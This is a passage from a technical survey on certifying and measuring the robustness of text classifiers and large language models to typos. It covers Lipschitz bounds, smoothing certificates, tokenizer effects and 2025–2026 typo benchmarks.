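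In a convolutional layer with a window of five characters, each character appears in five windows, once with each of the filter's five sets of weights. If a substitution changes the character's vector by some amount, the total change over all windows is at most that amount multiplied by the sum of the maximum stretches of the five sets. Insertions and deletions also change which characters share a window, so the bound must allow for this. The ReLU that follows never moves two numbers further apart, so its Lipschitz constant is 1.

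Summing the vectors across positions also has a Lipschitz constant of 1. A substitution changes the sum by the difference between two vectors, and an insertion or deletion changes it by one vector. In each case, the size of the change is exactly what the ERP distance counts for that edit. The constant of the last layer depends on how much the weights for two labels differ.

The constants multiply because each layer acts on the change that the previous one has let through. If the first layer can double a distance, the second can triple it and the third always halves it, the whole network can multiply it by at most $2\times3\times0.5=3$. In general,

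$$G\le M_1\times M_2\times\dots\times M_l,$$

where $M_i$ is the constant of layer $i$.

LipsLev divides the output of each layer by the layer's constant to keep this product small. Every layer then has a constant of at most 1, so the network does too. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of such methods, calls the result a 1-Lipschitz classifier in the sense of the Levenshtein distance. The classifier's certified radius is the margin, rounded down.

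LipsLev divides by the Lipschitz constants during training, so the network has to learn weights that separate the labels well without any layer amplifying a change. Making all the weights ten times larger would not help, because the division would cancel the increase. Dividing after ordinary training would not make a network more robust, because it would shrink the margins along with $G$.

The product of the layers' constants can be much larger than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. With a margin of 2.5, we could certify two edits using the true constant but none using the product. $G$ must also cover every edit to every possible text, including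 swaps between rare characters that would hardly matter in the text being certified.

### How much the proofs miss

For a single edit, trying every variant was feasible, so Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared the certificates with the results of that exhaustive test on AG News. They used networks trained for each of the three ways of measuring length. They also ran their attack Charmer on the same networks and computed interval bounds for them. All figures are percentages.

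| Value of $p$ | Clean accuracy | Under attack, 1 edit | Robust, 1 edit | Certified by intervals, 1 edit | Certified by LipsLev, 1 edit | Under attack, 2 edits | Certified by LipsLev, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 65.23 | 47.90 | 47.87 | 27.77 | 32.33 | 32.97 | 11.60 |
| 1 | 69.63 | 54.47 | 54.43 | 18.93 | 34.50 | 37.77 | 12.53 |
| 2 | 74.80 | 62.20 | 62.07 | 29.10 | 38.80 | 46.47 | 13.93 |

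With $p=2$, the attack missed a harmful edit in only about one item in 800, so almost all of the gap between the attack and the certificates at one edit comes from the proof method.

Out of 100 news items, the network with $p=2$ mislabelled about 25 before any edit. Another 13 were vulnerable to at least one edit that changed the label. About 23 were safe against every single edit, but the bound was too loose to certify them. The remaining 39 were certified. A tighter bound could certify up to 23 more items without any change to the network, but certifying the mislabelled and vulnerable items would require a more accurate or more robust network.

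The network's clean accuracy was low for this task. The small character network with ordinary training in the 2019 interval experiments reached 89.5% on AG News, and RoBERTa reached 94.84% in the smoothing experiments. Part of the difference from RoBERTa must come from RoBERTa's size and its pretraining on ordinary text. But changing $p$ alone shifted the clean accuracy of LipsLev's networks by almost ten points, which suggests that the limit on $G$ also lowers accuracy substantially.

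At two edits, exhaustive checking ran out of time, so the robust accuracy of the $p=2$ network could be between 13.93% and 46.47%. LipsLev certified at least about 30% of the items that were truly safe at that distance, compared with 63% at one edit. Some loss is expected because the method assumes that both edits do the maximum damage, even if no pair of edits in that text can.

LipsLev certified more items than the interval bounds for all three values of $p$, but the comparison favours LipsLev because the networks were trained for low Lipschitz constants rather than narrow ranges. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues had found in 2019 that interval bounds prove little for networks not trained for them.

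### Other texts and another way of training

The gap depends heavily on the task. On Fake-News, a collection of genuine and fabricated articles, LipsLev's certified accuracy was close to the accuracy under attack. On IMDB film reviews, the interval bounds certified more texts than LipsLev when one edit was allowed. Interval bounds start from the edits possible in a particular review, while $G$ must hold for all texts, so either bound can be tighter.

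The length of the articles may partly explain the good result on Fake-News. The network adds up evidence from all positions, so the margin can grow with the text, while one edit still changes it by at most 1. If each sentence adds 0.4 to the margin, one sentence is not enough to certify against even a single edit, but twenty give a margin of 8. The margin only grows like this if most of the text supports the same class. Film reviews are also long, but they often mix praise with complaints, which partly cancel out.

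A more obvious way to limit $G$ would be to leave the layers as they are and add a penalty to the training loss:

$$L(\theta)+\lambda\,G(\theta),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

With a weak penalty, a network can lower its loss by increasing its weights. This raises the margins but can raise the bound on $G$ much faster, so an accurate network may end up with no certificates. With a strong penalty, the network can most easily lower the bound by ignoring the text and giving nearly the same answer every time. Dividing by the constants removes the need to choose $\lambda$ and fixes the scale of the network, so training can lower the loss only by using the permitted sensitivity better.

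### One run instead of thousands

With $p=2$, LipsLev took 0.0097 seconds per news item, compared with 31.54 seconds for the interval bounds and 29.12 for trying every single edit, so it was about 3,000 times as fast as either. With $p=1$ and $p=\infty$, it was more than 10,000 times as fast as the interval bounds, which is the gain of four orders of magnitude that Abad Rocamora and colleagues report. The $p=2$ version is probably slower because it takes longer to calculate how far a set of weights can stretch a vector when length is measured in the ordinary (Euclidean) way.

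At one edit, the interval bounds were slightly slower than the exhaustive check for every value of $p$. They still have to run every one-edit variant through the first part of the network. The exhaustive check also gives the exact answer, so there was no reason to use the interval bounds on these networks. The main alternative to LipsLev at one edit is therefore the exhaustive check, but LipsLev also works when checking every variant takes too long.

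This matters more for long texts. When a text doubles in length, the number of single edits roughly doubles, and so does the time to run the classifier on each variant, so the exhaustive check takes about four times as long. With two edits, the number of variants roughly quadruples, so the check takes about eight times as long. LipsLev still needs only one run, which takes about twice as long. The constants depend only on the network's weights, so a developer can calculate them once after training and reuse them for every text.

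In their 2025 paper on adaptive deletion, Huang and colleagues object that the method works only for convolutional networks and that it gives much lower accuracy and much smaller guarantees than smoothing. The AG News results support them. In their own 2024 tests, smoothed RoBERTa had a clean accuracy of 93.33% and a median certified radius of two words, with 80% of the words deleted.

A radius of two words covers any single character edit. Most edits change one word. Replacing a letter with a space, as in "ch rming", counts as substituting one word and inserting another, and removing a space to join two words also counts as two word edits. Smoothed RoBERTa was therefore accurate and provably safe against any one-character edit on at least about half of the news items, while LipsLev certified 38.80%. The smoothing certificate also covers complete rewrites of up to two words, which could take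 dozens of character edits.

LipsLev has the advantage that its certificates are deterministic. Anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same radius, and none of the certificates is wrong by chance. LipsLev also needs far less computation, although the model it certifies is weaker. Smoothing needed 5,000 runs of RoBERTa for each text, whereas LipsLev needs one run of a small convolutional network, which is also much faster to run. For a service that must check millions of short messages, a guarantee that needs this little computation may be the only practical one, but only if the weaker classifier is good enough for the task.

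Image recognition has a similar trade-off. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, compared certificates for small changes to ImageNet photographs. Smoothing had a certified accuracy of 56.08% with 2,000 runs per image, while an earlier method that needs only one run reached 35.0% with a different network.

They propose giving up certainty about individual inputs instead. A fast test, such as a threshold on the model's confidence, decides which predictions to accept. They choose the threshold using a sample of clean, unlabelled inputs, so that on average at most 5% of future inputs can pass the test with a prediction that an attack has changed. The test accepted 56.11% of the images and needed 51 runs, 50 to choose the label and one to check it. Smoothing certified 70.06% of the images. Using full smoothing on every image the test rejected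 raised the combined share to 72.35%, at an average of 829 runs.

Zargarbashi and colleagues intend the method for language models too. But its guarantee covers the average over many inputs, so the method can fail repeatedly on one kind of text while the overall failure rate stays within the limit. It also assumes that the clean versions of future inputs resemble the sample. LipsLev's certificates don't depend on this assumption, because each one applies to a particular text.

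### Three obstacles to transformers

*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on ten years of such methods, describes LipsLev as a first step into language. The next step would be transformers such as BERT and today's large language models. When they presented LipsLev, Abad Rocamora and colleagues listed tokenizers, self-attention and scale as open problems. Research in 2025 and 2026 has made some progress on each, but mostly by showing how hard they are.

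LipsLev's networks take single characters as input, so one typo is one edit to the input. A transformer has a tokenizer before its first layer, and the tokenizer needs its own Lipschitz constant, the largest number of tokens that one character edit can insert, delete or replace. Many language models use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and joins neighbouring pieces according to an ordered list of merge rules. An early merge can allow or prevent others further along the text.

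In the preprint *The Left Ripple of Byte-Pair Encoding*, independent researcher Nidhögg (2026) analyses how far such changes can spread. With some lists of merge rules there is no limit, so the tokenizer has no finite Lipschitz constant. Under one list of six rules, the text "aabb" repeated 100 times becomes 100 tokens, each reading "aabb". Adding a single "b" to the front changes every token, giving 100 tokens that read "baab" and a final "b".

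GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a list that avoids this problem, because the rule that creates a token always comes before any rule that uses it. Nidhögg proves that with $m$ rules of this kind, one edit changes at most

$$\frac{(m+1)(m+2)}{2}$$

tokens. GPT-2 has 50,000 merge rules, so the limit is about 1.25 billion tokens, far too many to be of use in a certificate. It covers the worst possible list of that length, and the true constant for GPT-2's list may be far lower. The analysis also treats the text as one long string, whereas GPT-2 first splits it into word-like pieces and applies the rules within each, which keeps most of the change near the typo.

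Typical changes are much smaller. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) compared the token sequences of clean and noisy text for five tokenizers. At a noise level of 10%, character noise changed the sequence by 66% to 86% of its original length. If that level is the share of characters altered, and a token covers about four characters, each edit changed roughly two tokens on average. But a proof has to cover the worst case, and an attacker would look for the edits that change the most tokens.

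The next obstacle is self-attention, the part of a transformer that lets each token draw on all the others. It replaces each token's vector with a weighted average that gives more weight to vectors that match the token's own. Unlike the weights in a convolution, which are fixed after training, these weights depend on the text, so the factor by which a change can grow does too.

A very small example shows the effect. Take three tokens that are single numbers, 0, $c$ and $-c$, and let each weight be proportional to the exponential of the product of two tokens. The output for the first token is 0. If that token changes by a tiny amount, its output changes by

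$$\frac{1+2c^2}{3}$$

times as much. The factor is 1 for $c=1$, 67 for $c=10$ and 6,667 for $c=100$. Since it grows without limit, standard self-attention has no finite constant over all possible inputs. A particular model only receives vectors of limited size, so a finite limit can exist for it, but it may be enormous.

Insertions and deletions are another difficulty. An edit affects only a few windows of a convolution, but attention can spread its effect to every position. BERT also adds a position vector to each token's embedding, so an extra token near the start changes the input at every later position. A single insertion adds little to the ERP distance, but the position vectors can make it equivalent to many substitutions.

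These problems get worse in deeper models because the layers' constants multiply. Twenty layers, each with a constant of 2, would allow a factor of about a million. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) kept limits on transformers throughout training. One model with 145 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, had a limit below 10. It reached 21% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model's accuracy required raising the limit to $10^{264}$.

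That figure is an upper bound calculated from the weights, and the true sensitivity is almost certainly far lower. But a certificate has to use the bound, and no margin would be nearly that large. The limits also apply to changes in vectors rather than text, so a guarantee against typos would still need a Lipschitz constant for the tokenizer.

LipsLev itself divides out such factors, but a deep network trained that way may be heavily constrained. If each layer's worst case rarely coincides with the next layer's, every division removes more sensitivity than the guarantee requires, and the margins shrink as the network gets deeper.

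A more modest approach uses the same idea to bound only the end of a transformer. *WARP* (2026) describes correcting a language classifier's mistakes by changing the weights of one inner layer. The method ensures a minimum margin for each corrected text, then divides that margin by a Lipschitz constant for the remaining calculation. This constant is a manageable product because the calculation has only two sets of weights with one activation function between them. The resulting radius limits changes to the vector that enters the repaired layer. Converting it into a number of typos would require knowing how far a single edit can move that vector after passing through the tokenizer and all the attention layers below.

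## Typos in large language models, 2025–2026

Typos had little effect on large language models in some measurements from 2025 and 2026 but harmed their performance in others, depending on the model and task. These models might be expected to cope with typos because they learn from vastly more text than BERT did, including plenty of misspelled text. *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs* (2026) describes a method that deliberately misspells up to 5% of the words in a question to make a model's answers more varied, and it assumes that large models are "largely robust" to such changes. Nearly all the measurements use random typos, so they provide little evidence of how models handle typos chosen by an attacker.

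### Typos modelled on real keyboards

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MulTypo, a program that imitates typing slips on the keyboards of twelve languages. It picks longer words more often, favours positions towards the end of a word, and never changes the first letter. It also does not change numbers, whether written as digits or as words. It deletes a letter, inserts one, replaces one with the key to its left or right, or swaps two adjacent letters that a touch typist would type with different hands. Insertions make up about 15% of the edits, and each of the other three types about 28%. English readers judged 10 out of 15 sentences with these typos natural, compared with 4.8 out of 15 when the edits ignored the keyboard. Arabic readers saw no clear difference.

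Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models from three families (Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2), with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Half were base models, trained only to continue text, and half were instruction-tuned versions, trained further to follow requests. The tasks were natural language inference, reading comprehension, exam questions, school mathematics and translation. The typo rates were 10%, 40% and 70%, with 10% meaning one typo for every ten words. The task instructions contained no typos.

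On natural language inference, the Qwen models lost almost no accuracy at a 10% typo rate, and the OLMo models lost less than ten percentage points even at 70%. On mathematics, Qwen's accuracy fell from about 40% to about 27% at the highest rate. Zhao and colleagues conclude that typos disrupt multi-step reasoning more than classification.

This contrast is less clear in their detailed scores for one model, the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 with four billion parameters. The table gives its accuracy in per cent, averaged over the English, German, French and Hindi versions available for each task. The last two columns give its accuracy on the same mathematics problems with errors from Wikipedia's edit history and with random edits that don't depend on keyboard layout.

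| Typo rate | Inference, MulTypo | Mathematics, MulTypo | Mathematics, Wikipedia errors | Mathematics, random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55.8 | 53.8 | 53.3 | 46.9 |
| 40% | 49.3 | 42.7 | 36.2 | 26.0 |
| 70% | 43.2 | 38.8 | 16.4 | 12.0 |

Between the lowest and highest typo rates, accuracy fell by 12.6 points on inference and 15.0 on mathematics. But guessing scores about 33% on inference and almost nothing on mathematics, so the model lost more than half of its accuracy above guessing on inference and just over a quarter on mathematics. Small losses on inference may partly reflect scores that were already close to guessing.

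The source of the typos mattered more than the task. At 70%, random edits left less than a third of the accuracy that MulTypo's edits did. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because the models' training text already contained realistic typos. It may also be because MulTypo leaves numbers unchanged. If the random edits did not, some of them changed the problem itself. Some of the Wikipedia errors replace a word with one that has a different meaning, which could also change the problem.

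### Size, tuning and language

In two of the three families, Gemma and OLMo, larger models lost a smaller share of their scores. At a typo rate of 10%, the loss over all tasks fell from 9.9% for the smallest Gemma model to 3.7% for the largest, and from 9.5% to 4.3% for OLMo. The smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7%, and the one in between lost 8.2%. The smallest and largest Gemma models each lost slightly more than two points, but the smallest started from about 24 and the largest from about 61.

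Instruction tuning raised scores on clean text but did not reduce the number of points lost to typos. Tuned Gemma models fell from about 48% to 33% on mathematics at a typo rate of 40%. Tuned models often lost at least as many points as their base versions. Zhao and colleagues suggest this may mean tuned models are more brittle, but a model that starts with a higher score also has more points to lose. Adding more worked examples to the prompt did not narrow the gap between clean and misspelled text either.

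Losses also varied by language. At a 10% typo rate, Gemma lost 11.9% of its score in Russian and 10.6% in Bengali, but gained 2.0% in English. Qwen lost 17.5% in Bengali, 5.6% in English and 4.7% in Russian. Models generally did worse in languages with little training text, though the order of the languages differed between model families.

Other tests also found that neither a model's size nor its clean accuracy reliably predicts its robustness. *LANTERN* (2026) reports no clear link between size and robustness. On a test of reasoning over stories, Microsoft's Phi-4 lost 9.79%, while some smaller models improved slightly. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on working out what a user wants from a short message. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest clean accuracy, but typos lowered its accuracy by nearly nine times as many points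 as they did for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its successor of the same size. The test used 500 messages and a single random set of typos.

### GPT-5.4 and smaller models in 2026

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested models including GPT-5.4, a 2026 OpenAI model that is no longer the company's newest. They changed one letter in 10% of the words, replacing it with one from a neighbouring key or swapping it with the next letter. The four tasks were yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), everyday physical reasoning (PIQA), choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) and school mathematics (GSM8K). All figures are accuracies in per cent.

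| Model | Four tasks, clean | Four tasks, keyboard | Four tasks, swap | GSM8K, clean | GSM8K, keyboard | GSM8K, swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 97 | 93 | 82 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 | 96 | 87 | 73 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 87.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 | 85 | 81 | 67 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (2026) | 86.9 | 73.2 | 70.2 | 84.5 | 70.6 | 56.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B (2024) | 80.4 | 68.0 | 63.2 | 80.4 | 72.9 | 58.6 |
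| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 69.6 | 55.0 | 53.9 | 69.8 | 51.8 | 42.0 |
| Mistral 7B (v0.3, 2024) | 58.8 | 47.6 | 45.9 | 39.7 | 27.6 | 20.1 |

Every model lost accuracy, but the mathematics scores exaggerate the weakness, because these typos could fall on numbers. If a swap turns 15 apples into 51, a model that correctly solves the altered problem is marked wrong. Among problems that the four smaller models had solved before the swaps, Zhu and colleagues found that the models got 77% wrong when a swap hit a number and 33% when it did not. This may also explain why swaps reduced every model's accuracy on GSM8K more than keyboard slips did. Swapping two digits always gives another plausible number, whereas a keyboard slip can replace a digit with a letter.

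Typos also lowered accuracy on PIQA, where changed numbers can't explain the losses. Keyboard slips reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy from 95% to 79% with reasoning off. When Zhu and colleagues misspelled 30% of the words, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell to 49%, no better than guessing between the two answers.

GPT-5.4 did worse on misspelled text with its reasoning mode on, although this mode lets it work through a problem before answering. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a long chain of reasoning carries early misreadings forward. The evidence for the drop is thin because they tested the OpenAI models on only 100 questions per task. The difference under keyboard slips is 23 answers out of 400, and 14 of those come from HellaSwag. Reasoning helped slightly on PIQA.

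The size of the loss also varied greatly between experiments in the same study. With keyboard slips in a tenth of the words, Llama 3.1 8B lost 18 points on GSM8K in the main test, 5 in a comparison of prompt lengths and 38 in an experiment on 100 problems. The experiments used different samples and prompts. Typos consistently lowered accuracy, but a single figure for how much a given model loses to them means little.

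Repairing the text before the model answered did not reliably help. A spell-checker recovered 3 of the 10 answers that Llama 3.1 8B had lost to keyboard slips on 100 BoolQ questions, but the model lost 4 more answers when the spell-checker was used after swaps on GSM8K. These differences are too small to mean much. When the model was asked to correct its own prompt, its accuracy on BoolQ fell from 73% to 13% because it rewrote parts of the passage that the questions depended on. No repair method can restore a changed number without access to the original.

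### How far token splitting explains the losses

Zhu and colleagues trace the damage to the tokenizer, which splits a misspelled word into unusual pieces. Adding "um" and "you know" to the prompt hardly changed accuracy, so extra length alone does little harm. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, likewise found that those with more whole-word tokens tended to be more fragile, whereas a tokenizer that uses small pieces splits a misspelled word much as it splits the correct spelling.

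Unusual splitting alone seems to do little harm, however. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on correctly written Chinese text split into single characters instead of the usual tokens. Accuracy fell only from 77.8% to 74.2% on exam questions and from 78.8% to 76.8% on mathematics. Zhu and colleagues found similarly that, with Llama 3.3 70B, errors typical of scanned text split words more than swaps did but reduced accuracy on GSM8K less, from 95% on clean text to 91%, compared with 79% for swaps. They attribute the difference to scanning errors producing more familiar pieces, but the swaps may also have changed more numbers.

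Models apparently use the pieces of a misspelled word to work out what it should have been. Zhu and colleagues found that these pieces often received a larger share of the models' attention than their share of the prompt. When they reduced the attention to unusual tokens, accuracy did not recover, and on GSM8K it fell by up to 31 points.

### Why scrambled words stay recoverable

The rest of a sentence can also reveal which word a misspelling stands for. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) studied this for words with scrambled letters. It sorted the inner letters of every word alphabetically, as Jones and colleagues did in their codes against rearranged letters, so that "embedding" became "ebddeimng". Sorting loses information only when it makes two different words identical, as it does with "form" and "from".

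Such collisions are rare in a list of English words. In the British National Corpus, a collection of British speech and writing, only 1,372 (0.12%) of about 1.09 million different words shared their sorted form with another word. Sorting the first and last letters too raised the number to 13,904 (1.27%).

Some of these words are very common, though. Judging by their average frequencies, the 1,372 words occur about 2.5 million times in a corpus of about 100 million words, or roughly once every 40 words. When all letters are sorted, the colliding words, such as "with" and "whit" or "how" and "who", make up more than a third of the running text. The rarity of collisions therefore can't be the whole explanation, especially for fully scrambled words, and many words can only be identified from context.

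To test whether it does, Sperduti and Moreo hid each colliding word in its sentence and compared the scores that BERT gave to the candidates. BERT gave the right word the highest score in 96.58% of 2.55 million sentences for inner-letter sorting, and in 97.01% of 36 million for full sorting. It was correct 99.7% of the time for "form" and "from", but only 39.1% of the time for "spectre" and "sceptre", since both fit many of the same sentences. Always choosing the more common word might also score well, so the averages don't isolate the effect of context. The other words in each sentence were also spelled normally, whereas a reader of scrambled text has to work out those words too.

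Sperduti and Moreo then trained three small versions of BERT from scratch on Wikipedia, using ordinary text, text with sorted inner letters and text with fully sorted words. After 500,000 training steps, their average scores on eight language tasks were 0.712, 0.675 and 0.694. With four times as much training, the inner-letter model reached 0.709, while the fully sorted one stayed at 0.694. Both of these models did particularly badly at judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The averages suggest that other cues can replace most of the information carried by the order of inner letters, although the model trained on ordinary text did not get the extra training.

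Sperduti and Moreo's small models learned a consistent new spelling for each word. They can read any scrambled word once a program has sorted its letters, but they did not learn to read randomly scrambled text directly. Sperduti and Moreo did not test any large language models. They cite other researchers' finding that large language models rely more on a scrambled word's form than on its context, so the explanation that fits the small models may not apply to large ones.

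### Fine-tuning on character noise

Noise training had helped translation models in 2019, and *When Is Noise Response Universal?* tested it on Qwen2.5, a family of models from 2024. Two models were fine-tuned to sort news and judge film reviews, once on clean text and once with random character replacements in part of the training text. Each cell in the table gives accuracy in per cent after clean training and then after noisy training, and the column headings give the share of characters replaced in the test.

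| Model and task | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, news | 67 / 68 | 67 / 69 | 62 / 67 | 46 / 59 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, reviews | 90 / 87 | 79 / 77 | 71 / 68 | 57 / 62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, news | 76 / 72 | 76 / 73 | 76 / 71 | 61 / 66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reviews | 91 / 91 | 83 / 88 | 71 / 77 | 55 / 74 |

Noisy training lowered clean performance by three points in one case and four in another, although the paper describes clean performance as preserved. In both cases, the training also lowered accuracy at moderate noise levels and helped only when 30% of characters were wrong. At that level, about five in six five-letter words contain an error. Even at 10%, about two in five do, which is far more than in most people's typing. The benefit of this training for ordinary typos is therefore uncertain and depends on the model and task.

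In another trial, fine-tuning the last four layers of a finished model on noisy text brought its task accuracy close to zero. A learning rate ten times lower, which makes each adjustment smaller, avoided this but gained only five to eight points on film reviews.

The accuracy tests used the same kind of noise as the training, so they can't show whether the protection transfers to other typos. A separate test measured how far noise shifted a model's next-token predictions, on a scale from 0 to about 0.69. Extra training on character noise cut the average shift under character noise from 0.30 to 0.17, and so did extra training on text with missing words. Robustness may therefore transfer from one kind of noise to the other, but the comparison was with models that had no extra training, so some of the improvement could have come from further training of any kind. A smaller shift also doesn't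 mean that the predictions are correct.

Avoiding word pieces altogether may work better. The same paper compared CANINE, a 2022 model that reads single characters, with BERT and two similar models, after training all four in the same way to judge how alike two sentences are. With 10% of characters replaced, CANINE kept 70% of its score on clean text, while the others kept between 49% and 55%. When words were missing instead, all four kept between 85% and 90%. CANINE is small by current standards and doesn't generate text, so its advantage may not hold for a large model that reads characters or bytes (the numbers computers use to store text). Zhu and colleagues list byte-aware models among the most promising remedies, but they did not test one.

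### Random typos and chosen typos

A model can have high average accuracy under random typos but very low accuracy under worst-case typos. If each test question has 1,000 possible one-letter typos and five of them make the model answer wrongly, accuracy under random typos is 99.5%, but robust accuracy is zero.

Repeating a random test doesn't show how well a model would withstand an attacker who chooses the typos. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) regenerated its whole set of typos with two further random draws, and average accuracy moved by at most 0.07 points. The average is therefore reliable, but different questions may fail in each draw, and an attacker can use all of those failures. Errors in single Korean letters, which are written together in syllable blocks, lowered average accuracy in Google's Gemini 3.1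 Flash-Lite and in Qwen3-235B, a model with 235 billion parameters.

Searches for harmful typos have mostly targeted older or smaller models. In 2024, the Charmer attack changed more than 93% of Llama 2's correct answers on three tasks. Gan and colleagues showed in 2024 that a few typos can substantially weaken a large model's reasoning, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026). *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) used typos, among other changes, to attack the confidence that Llama 3 8B states in its answers.

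There is no known comparable search against GPT-5.4 or any other leading model from 2026. GPT-5.4's 93% accuracy on mathematics questions with random keyboard slips is therefore only an upper limit on its robust accuracy for those questions, which could be much lower.

Such a search is difficult to run from outside the company. Charmer relies on the model's scores, but commercial services usually return only text or a few of the probabilities. It also needs roughly 1,300 runs per edit, so making one edit in each of 100 film-review sentences would take about 130,000 runs. On mathematics problems, the search would also have to keep the numbers unchanged, or it would succeed by changing the question.

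## What a certificate is worth in use, 2025–2026

Whether a certified radius of five means protection against five typos depends on what counts as an edit. Huang and colleagues counted whole words in their CERT-ED experiments, although their definition also allows pieces of words. This unit describes how the attacker edits the text and can differ from the tokens the model receives. AdaptDel, also by Huang and colleagues, counts words too. It deletes whole words, joins the rest back into a text, and only then passes it to RoBERTa's tokenizer.

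### How many typos fit in a radius

Word pieces would have been a much less useful unit. BERT splits the typo "inspird" into three pieces instead of one, so it would count as three token edits (one substitution and two insertions). Two such typos would take six edits, so a radius of five would cover only one. The same radius would cover five typos like "robustnesss", which add only one piece each. A user couldn't tell from the radius alone how many typos it covered.

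When edits are counted in words, any misspelling of "downbeat" is one edit, whether it is "dwnbeat", "d0wnb3at" or a string of random letters. Replacing it with "upbeat" is also one edit, as is inserting a long web address that has no spaces. Only typos that add or remove a space count as two edits, so a radius of $r$ words covers at least $r/2$ typos, rounded down, wherever they fall.

The table applies this to CERT-ED's median radii. The last column gives the number of typos in a text of average length if one word in ten has a typo, the lowest rate used in the 2025 MulTypo tests of large language models.

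| Task | Median radius in words | Typos covered, spaces untouched | Typos covered anywhere | Typos at one per ten words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| IMDB | 2 | 2 | 1 | 23 |
| SpamAssassin | 6 | 6 | 3 | 23 |
| LUN | 6 | 6 | 3 | 27 |
| SatNews | 8 | 8 | 4 | 38 |

The certificates are useful against an attacker who wants to change very little of the text. They cover too few changes to guarantee the label of a text full of ordinary mistakes, although the classifier may still label it correctly.

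The method works with any way of splitting the text, so a developer could choose characters as the unit. But deleting 90% of the characters would leave less than one letter of "downbeat" on average, and a classifier could hardly learn from that.

The radius also depends on which edits the attacker can make. Suppose a spammer only adds harmless words to an email, and the filter labels 95% of the shortened copies as spam. At a deletion rate of 90%, the general certificate covers five edits, but the formula for insertions alone covers 21. If the spammer adds 21 words, about 11% of the copies lose all of them and so match copies of the original email. Even if the 5% of copies not labelled spam were all in this group, they would make up only 46% of it, so the filter would still label the original email as spam.

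### Approving texts with a single run

Huang and colleagues measured how long smoothing takes on an Nvidia A100 data-centre processor. With 5,000 runs of RoBERTa per text, CERT-ED needed 3.3 seconds for an average email and AdaptDel+ needed 1.9. One processor could therefore handle about 26,000 emails a day with CERT-ED. Running the model took nearly all of this time, so a larger model would increase the time almost in proportion.

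The proxy certificates that Zargarbashi and colleagues tested on photographs replace most of these runs with a confidence threshold. To set it for text, a developer would follow these steps:

1. Collect a few hundred clean, unlabelled texts of the kind the system will receive.
2. Run the full certificate on each text and mark the ones it cannot certify. Only approving a marked text can be a mistake.
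3. Make one randomly shortened copy of each text and record the model's confidence in the predicted label.
4. Choose the lowest threshold that lets few enough of the marked texts pass.

If $k$ of the marked texts pass and the sample contains $n$ texts, "few enough" means

$$\frac{1+k}{n+1}\le\alpha_r .$$

As a precaution, the extra 1 in the numerator counts the next text as a wrong approval. The limit $\alpha_r$ is stricter than the promised error rate $\alpha$ because an attacker can also edit a text to help it pass the test. For text, Zargarbashi and colleagues use $\alpha_r=p^r\alpha$, where $p$ is the deletion rate and $r$ is the number of edits. With $\alpha=5\%$, $p=0.9$ and $r=2$, the limit is 4.05%, so up to 19 marked texts in a sample of 499 may pass. In use, the system makes one fresh shortened copy of each new text and checks whether the confidence is above the threshold.

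They tested this on AG News, with CERT-ED as the full certificate. CERT-ED covers all three kinds of edit, while they describe the fast test as covering only inserted words. All figures are percentages, and the last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Edits | Certified by the full method | Approved by the fast test | Wrong approvals, share of all texts | Wrong approvals, share of approved texts |
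|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.3 | 70.7 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 2 | 77.9 | 45.2 | 4.1 | 9 |
| 3 | 61.8 | 23.9 | 3.7 | 15 |
| 4 | 38.8 | 10.3 | 3.7 | 36 |
| 5 | 14.6 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 73 |

The method meets its guarantee that wrong approvals stay below 5% of all texts. But at five edits the test approves so few texts that almost three quarters of its approvals are wrong by this measure. "Wrong" here seems to mean that the full certificate could not certify the text, since without any edits the test approved every text, the full method certified 98.5%, and the reported error was 1.5%. Some of the wrongly approved texts may therefore be safe, and almost all the approved texts had the correct label. Still, it would be a serious mistake to treat an approval at five edits as 95% reliable.

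The claim about inserted words also appears to contain a mistake. The formula assumes that $r$ insertions can multiply a text's chance of passing by at most $1/p^r$. Suppose a test passes exactly those copies that contain the word "offer". At a deletion rate of 90%, inserting the word once into a text that lacks it raises the chance of passing from zero to 10%, which no multiple of zero can equal. The limit does hold for an attacker who removes words, so the guarantee seems to cover deletions instead.

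Insertions and substitutions are harder because a single one can raise the chance of passing by as much as 10 percentage points at that deletion rate. The method allows only 5%, so it cannot approve any text when calibrated with one copy per text. The table is therefore better evidence of how often a fast test can agree with the full certificate than of protection against padded text.

### What the saving amounts to

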